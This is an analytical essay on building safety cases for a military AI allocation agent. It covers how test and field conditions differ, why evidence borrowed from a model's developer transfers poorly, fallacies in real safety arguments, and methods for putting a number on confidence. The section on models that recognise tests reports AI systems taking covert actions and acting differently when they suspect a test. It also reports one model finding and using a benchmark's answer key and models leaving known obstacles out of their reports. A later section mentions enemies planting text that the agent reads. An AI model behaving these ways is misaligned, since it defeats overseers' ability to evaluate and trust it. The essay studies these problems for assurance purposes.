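### The four correspondences

The fielded agent may differ from the tested one in its memory, model version, data feeds and the other agents that write to it. Before the first fielding, testers can't start from a copy of the fielded agent's memory, because that memory doesn't exist yet.

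Test and field conditions always differ somewhat, and most differences are harmless. Invented names for the simulated units hardly matter, but it matters a great deal if the simulated planning system includes every screening task and the real one is missing some. The team has to explain why each difference it knows about wouldn't raise the failure rate, which it can't do for differences that nobody has noticed.

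Part of the difficulty with the sampled points is arithmetic. The agent's overall failure rate in the field is the sum of w_k × p_k over all types of situation, where w_k is the share of its work that type k makes up and p_k is the proportion of those situations in which it fails. Tests estimate p_k only for the types they include. Suppose 1% of fielded proposals come from a type that no tester thought of, and the agent mishandles one in ten of those. That alone produces six failures in 6,000 proposals, so the agent would use up the claim's whole allowance even if it made no other errors.

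An accurate measure can still miss what the commander cares about. The script records a warning if the text contains one, but the officer's display may cut the text off after two lines, so the officer may not see the warning.

A close match between the tests and the field in one respect can't make up for a poor match in another. Thousands more simulated runs would not show how the agent performs on the screening tasks missing from the tests.

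Richard and colleagues identify eight assumptions that established test methods make. The right-hand column, added here, shows which correspondence each assumption mainly supports.

| Assumption | What testers take for granted | Correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can specify the relevant behaviour and divide it into classes | Sampled points |
| Specifiable inputs | They can specify the system's inputs when they design the test | Conditions |
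| Fixed integration surface | The connected platforms, services and tools are known before deployment and stay representative | Article |
| Repeatable behaviour | Repeated trials under fixed conditions are independent draws from a stable process | Sampled points |
| Current evidence | Results remain valid until somebody declares a change to the configuration | Article |
| Stable objective | The objective used to judge behaviour stays the same from test design through execution | Measures |
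| Composability | A component's behaviour in tests is a reliable guide to its behaviour in the assembly | Article |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has the awareness, authority and time to prevent unacceptable behaviour | Conditions |

Some assignments are debatable. The first assumption also affects measures, because testers can't score behaviour unless they can specify what is acceptable. A single property of an agent can damage several correspondences. For example, memory that builds up during a test changes the article under test and makes later runs depend on earlier ones.

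### How far the finding carries

Richard and colleagues conclude that the properties of agents weaken all eight assumptions, and that this undermines the argument connecting the evidence to the claims, but not the evidence or the claims themselves.

To reach this conclusion, the researchers first collected the 240 practices from 26 public documents. They counted a practice only if the source described a distinct activity in enough detail to show what it examined, at which stage and against what criterion. They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test, keeping an assumption only if the description stated or directly implied it. Finally, they worked out how an agent's properties would violate each assumption. The interviews, with people they knew personally, added context or qualified points from the literature.

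This procedure works well for showing that a method depends on an assumption. A manual that tells testers to try one case from each class presupposes that the cases in a class behave alike. But reading manuals can't show how often that assumption fails for a fielded agent, or by how much. Richard and colleagues say they mostly inferred the strain. They also warn that public documents under-represent informal practice, such as the craft of people who run test ranges, so testers may do things that the documents omit.

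Given this finding, a team that relies on one of these methods must give the fielding authority a reason to think the method's assumption holds for this agent. The finding doesn't show that fielded agents do worse than expected from their tests. Some assumptions have separate experimental support, such as the work on repeated runs and stored memories described earlier, though it comes from civilian tasks. Others rest mainly on reasoning.

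The division between argument and evidence is also too simple. If a model-based judge evaluates a trajectory incorrectly, the evidence is wrong before anyone builds an argument on it.

A direct test of the argument from tests to the field would compare the failure rates that testers predicted for several agents with their failure rates in service. No such comparison for C2 agents seems to be public.

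### Evidence borrowed from a model developer

A team that buys a commercial model will probably want to cite the developer's tests, which developers publish in documents called system cards. The team has good reason to, because the developer has more computing power and more specialists than most ministries and can examine the model's internal workings, which a customer usually can't.

But the developer gathered its evidence for other purposes, which weakens all four correspondences. It may have tested an early version of the model, with different instructions and tools. The tasks may have been chats or programming problems, selected to reveal misuse, and the measure may have been how often the model refused. Such evidence doesn't directly show whether an allocation agent recognises a screening task in a badly written order.

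Even the way people phrase their messages can affect a test result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work by AISI on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was a question. Staff officers often write statements, such as "3rd Battalion is free from noon", so results from a developer's tests that used questions could badly mislead them.

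A team can check how well borrowed evidence transfers by rerunning part of the test in its own configuration. Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly identified the main task in 99% of 10,000 documents. The team tries 100 orders from its own headquarters, and the model gets 91 right. The 95% interval for that result runs from about 84% to 95%, so the developer's figure doesn't hold for these orders. The 10,000 documents made the developer's estimate very precise, but it was a precise estimate for the wrong documents. (All of these figures are invented.)

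Reported failures are easier to use than reported successes. If the developer says that the model sometimes leaves known obstacles out of its reports, the team has a specific defeater to investigate, though it may find that the control loop prevents the problem.

To use successful test results, the team needs to know which model version, instructions and tools were used, which safeguards were on, and how many attempts the developer made. A supplier might reasonably refuse to disclose some of this for security or commercial reasons. In that case, the results can guide the team's own tests but shouldn't support a claim about the fielded agent.

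### Models that recognise tests

A test can closely match the field and still mislead if the model can tell the two apart and behaves differently in each. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, trained the models o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. In tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

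The training also made the models more aware of their situation, including the possibility that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested, and rarer when they added it. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that part of the improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

Those models are now old, and the 2026 results suggest that newer ones are better at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether somebody seemed to need the output for a practical task. From the answers, they calculated how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. The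 models scored between 76% and 89%, where guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

Researchers drew out this ability with direct questions, so Li and colleagues regard the result as an upper bound on what models would notice unprompted, provided that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked. The real transcripts came from public collections of chats and coding sessions, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a model could tell an exercise from a war.

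Unprompted recognition is harder to measure. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of it in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming benchmark and 16% of a test involving destructive code, but in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment evaluation, Claude Opus 4.7 said in only about 9% of transcripts that it might be in a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested in its environments, and treats this as a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. If a team searches the allocation agent's reasoning for the word "exercise" and finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the agent did not recognise the test.

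#### Does recognition change what a model does?

The argument from tests to the field sometimes clearly breaks. In March 2026, Anthropic described how Claude Opus 4.6 identified the web research benchmark its questions came from, found the answer key and used it. Its score then reflected its skill at finding the key as well as at research.

Other results are mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, either in a single exchange or in continuous control of a simulated robot. Among runs with visible reasoning, models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of the single exchanges and 6% of the control tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs where it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others.

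Another possible explanation for that gap is that the most obviously dangerous tasks both look like tests and encourage caution. *SayDo* reports no systematic effect on outcomes when models recognised a test. In one run, the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then carried out the dangerous pour anyway.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which changing a model's awareness of a test altered its safety-related behaviour, with the size and direction of the change depending on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because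 the model appeared to recognise the test. That was defensible, since the evaluator couldn't tell whether the results would hold outside the test.

Suppose the allocation agent recognises a share r of the test runs as tests, never fails in those, and sees nothing test-like in the field. Then only the remaining runs are evidence about the field. If r is 26%, the 2,995 clean runs count as about 2,216, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 740. If r is 90%, they count as about 300, and the limit is 1 in 100. The agent could instead become careless when it recognises a test, if it concludes that nothing in a simulation has consequences, and the tests would then overstate the failure rate in the field.

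Averaging more runs can't reveal whether a model behaves differently in tests and in real use. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One always shows a behaviour in tests and never in real use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Over an equal mix of tests and real use, both average 50%. A programme that runs only simulations is in a worse position, because it has no observations from real use.

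How well a test result carries over to the field depends on the claim it supports. If the agent overlooked a screening task in a test, that still shows it can do so. The test is weaker evidence of how often the agent does so in the field, where the rate may exceed a limit even if the test rate was well below it. In an example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, against a limit of 10%. If being in a test suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the real rate is 25%.

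Military exercises may be particularly easy for a model to recognise. US Army exercises often take place in invented countries such as Atropia and Donovia, whose names appear in many public documents. A team could replace these names with real ones, add the gaps and delays of real reporting, and test whether the model can tell exercise transcripts from real ones. Li and colleagues recommend reporting how recognisable an evaluation is alongside its results.

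A better solution is shadow running, in which the agent receives the live feeds of a working headquarters but its proposals go to testers instead of officers. The agent sees far fewer signs that it is being tested, because nearly everything it reads is real. But testers have to wait for the situations they want to see, and the moments before a major attack are rare.

### An enemy who adapts

The differences between test and field discussed so far are unintended, but an enemy will look for the ones that matter and create more. Kapusta and colleagues list deceptive data and the corruption of training data among the threats to military AI, and call for rigorous attempts to break the system before fielding.

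A failure rate from random sampling is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail against an enemy that can trigger failures deliberately. Suppose that one situation in 10,000 always makes the agent strip the screen without a warning. The agent then fails a tenth as often as the claim allows. But if an enemy discovers the situation and can recreate it, perhaps by imitating a particular kind of readiness report, the enemy can make the agent fail at will.

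Dykstra explains that the attacker has the advantage because the defender is uncertain about the whole system, while the attacker needs to understand only one path through it. Planting text in what the agent reads is also often easier than deceiving a trained officer. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the enemy may be able to buy access to the same model and practise attacks on it.

Kapusta and colleagues suggest treating adversaries as an external cause of risk in the ordinary risk assessment. This ensures that the team considers them, but the usual combination of severity and probability works poorly here. An enemy may choose its attack based on which weaknesses the team has left open, so the probability of an attack can change when the enemy learns of a weakness.

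The team can instead report how much effort went into attacking the agent. For example, four specialists who knew the report format might have spent two weeks trying to make the agent strip the screen and failed. That result is informative, but it gives no failure rate and applies only to attackers with similar skill, access and time. Once the agent is fielded, the enemy can learn how it responds by watching which units move. A standing group of testers would therefore need to keep attacking the agent, using whatever tricks the enemy has been seen to try.

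### Flawed reasoning in real safety cases

People can reason badly from good evidence. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examines three real safety cases for faulty reasoning. Two reviewers read each case separately and then agreed on which of their objections were justified.

Reviewers found 29 fallacies in a case for reducing the vertical distance between aircraft in European airspace, 14 in a preliminary case for managing that airspace as a whole, and two in a case for storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay. In the first case, a claim that the design of flight crew training was valid rested on four statements, three of which said only that somebody had specified parts of the training. Defence programmes could easily make the same mistake by treating proof that a test plan exists as evidence of what the tests found.

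The airspace management case based its conclusion that the whole airspace was safe on arguments that each region was safe. It left out handovers of aircraft between controllers in adjacent regions. The reviewers called this fallacious composition. Their list of 33 fallacies also includes "oversimplification", which means using results from a model of the system as evidence without showing that the model matches the system. The untested step in the allocation agent's case fits this definition almost exactly.

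The counts are rough. Both reviewers helped write the paper, and two of the three cases were preliminary. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. In the first case, one found 15 fallacies and the other 18, but only four were the same, partly because one reviewer stopped marking an error that kept recurring. The study judged only the form of the arguments, so it doesn't show that any of these systems was unsafe.

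#### Nimrod and confirmation bias

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers and that a careful one could have prevented the accident.

The review found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about 30 years, and that producing the safety case became a matter of paperwork. The contractor left about 40% of the identified hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the work was accepted as complete. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them much shorter and easier to understand.

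Greenwell and colleagues left wishful thinking out of their list of fallacies because it was very unlikely to appear explicitly in a safety argument. The Nimrod case suggests that it can cause harm without being written down. A headquarters could similarly assume that the allocation agent is safe because an officer approves every move and nothing has gone wrong yet.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the task of showing that a system is safe tends to lead people to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret ambiguous evidence in its favour. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. She wanted engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe.

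Her criticism applies strongly to a programme with a deadline and a supplier who gets paid on acceptance, but less to written arguments in general, because an engineer who looks for hazards must eventually explain why the remaining ones are tolerable. The Nimrod review recommended keeping safety cases and improving them.

### What better practice can fix

Recording defeaters partly answers Leveson, because it makes the search for objections a visible part of the work. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters, which could help a team notice kinds of objection it has overlooked. But a team with confirmation bias can also fill a list with easy defeaters and answer all of them.

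Independent reviewers are a better safeguard if they can delay acceptance and don't report to the programme. Manual reviews are labour-intensive and depend on expensive expertise, according to Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*. The disagreement between Greenwell's reviewers suggests that one reviewer isn't enough.

The overlap between two reviewers who work separately also gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both missed. In the airspace management case, the first reviewer found ten fallacies and the second found eight, with four in common. The second reviewer therefore found 40% of the fallacies the first had found. If that reviewer also found 40% of all the fallacies, there were about 20, and both reviewers missed about six. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that the reviewers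 work independently and that all fallacies are equally easy to find. Subtle errors are usually harder to find, so the true number could well be higher.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 (2020) makes the argument itself more rigorous. The team builds the case from a small set of standard steps, each with a side-claim that explains why the claims or evidence below it are enough. The reasoning between claims should be as deductive as possible, so that any doubt is about statements a reviewer can find and challenge. The team then looks for defeaters and records the doubts that remain.

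For the allocation agent, the side-claim would be that the simulated headquarters resembles the real one in everything that affects this failure. Nobody could fully establish that, and it is useful to know this before an offensive. A team might then weaken the conclusion or test particular differences. But the method only exposes the gap, so a team might also just write the side-claim down and move on.

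Assurance 2.0 also evaluates evidence by how well it distinguishes a true claim from a false one. Suppose the claim is that the agent can handle screening units whose tasks are missing from the database. No tasks were missing in the simulation, so a clean record was just as likely whether the claim was true or false, and the 2,995 runs provide no evidence either way.

### Putting a number on confidence

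A fielding authority with 50 claims to consider might want a single figure for how much confidence they justify together. One family of methods uses Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows an assessor to separate evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. For each claim, the assessor assigns a belief b, a disbelief d and an uncertainty u, which add up to 1. If a conclusion needs all the claims below it to be true, and the assessor treats them as independent, a simple version calculates:

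belief in the conclusion = b₁ × b₂ × … × bₙ

disbelief in the conclusion = 1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂) … (1 − dₙ)

The rest is uncertainty. Suppose an assessor gives these invented values to three claims about the allocation agent:

| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test runs were independent and correctly scored | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The simulation resembles the theatre where it matters | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
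| The database lists the screening tasks correctly | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

In this result, nearly half of the total is ignorance, which more evidence could reduce. An assessor who reported only "36% confident" would leave this out.

In a 2017 study, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 proposed methods for quantifying confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, and five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' own examples and showed that every method could give implausible results. They also objected that the proposers usually offered a plausible illustration instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system.

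Multiplying confidence scores can mislead because the result depends on how many claims the argument is divided into. An expert might say 0.9 when asked whether the simulation is realistic. Asked separately about its network, orders, reports, terrain and staff, the same expert might say 0.9 each time, and the product would be 0.59 on the same evidence. Averaging the scores can instead hide a zero. Seven claims at 0.95 and one at zero average 0.83, although the claim at zero may be the one about the flank.

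Supporters of these methods can fairly reply that phrases such as "high confidence" hide the same judgments and are harder to check. The numbers help show which doubt affects the result most, and so what the next week of testing should cover. But a rule that the authority may field any agent with a score above 0.8 would require far more reliable numbers than anyone has shown these methods can produce.

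### The example's argument, assembled

Lee and colleagues state which kinds of reasoning, such as deductive or statistical, link the parts of a safety case. The table labels the reasoning for the allocation agent in a similar way and adds a label for steps that the team has assumed. It is based on the assumption that the team has corrected the timing problem in the warning rule and that officers caught all 14 errors that testers planted.

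| Starting point | Conclusion | Kind of inference |
|---|---|---|
| 2,995 clean, independent runs | In the simulation, the tested copy fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 proposals | Statistical, at 95% confidence |
| The failure rate in the simulation | The fielded agent stays within the same limit in theatre | Assumed |
| The rule's text and a check of every case | A proposal that passes through the check carries a warning if the database shows that the move would unscreen the main effort | Deductive |
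| The rule's guarantee | Real screening units are protected | Assumed, unless an audit of the database and of possible bypasses supports it |
| 14 planted errors caught out of 14 | Officers catch more than 80% of errors like these | Statistical, at 95% confidence |
| The catch rate for planted errors | Officers catch more than 80% of the agent's real errors | Assumed |
| An expiry date and a list of changes | Nothing that matters changes unnoticed within 30 days | Assumed |
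| All the conclusions above | On average, fewer than six bad proposals in 30 days, of which fewer than 1.2 get past an officer | Deductive |

Even if all four assumptions held, the two statistical results would together guarantee only 90% confidence, because each could be wrong 5% of the time. This loss of confidence is a minor problem compared with the assumptions.

The weakest inference is the one from the simulation to the theatre. The audit can check the database, new planted errors can test the officers again, and monitoring can detect some changes within the 30 days. But the assurance case so far contains no evidence about whether the simulation left out something important. The other parts of the case also provide less protection than they seem to, because a single omission can defeat several of them at once.

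Suppose the simulated database was complete, but in theatre the screening task is missing for 15% of the screening units that the agent proposes to move. With 60 such proposals in 30 days, nine would concern a unit whose task isn't recorded. Without that record, neither the agent nor the rule would add a warning. If officers catch only one in ten errors of this kind, as in the earlier example, about eight would get through instead of 1.2. The test record would still show no failures, the proof of the rule would still be correct, and the officers would still have caught every planted error.

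The team could look for this problem with 15 days of shadow running. For each of about 3,000 proposals, someone would telephone the unit and ask what it was doing. At three minutes a call, that is ten hours of work a day, which two people could share. If they found no proposal that would have stripped the screen without a warning, and the proposals were independent, the team would have support for the 1 in 1,000 limit from data collected in a real headquarters. The data would still come from the weeks before the offensive, when the enemy had not yet seen the agent at work.
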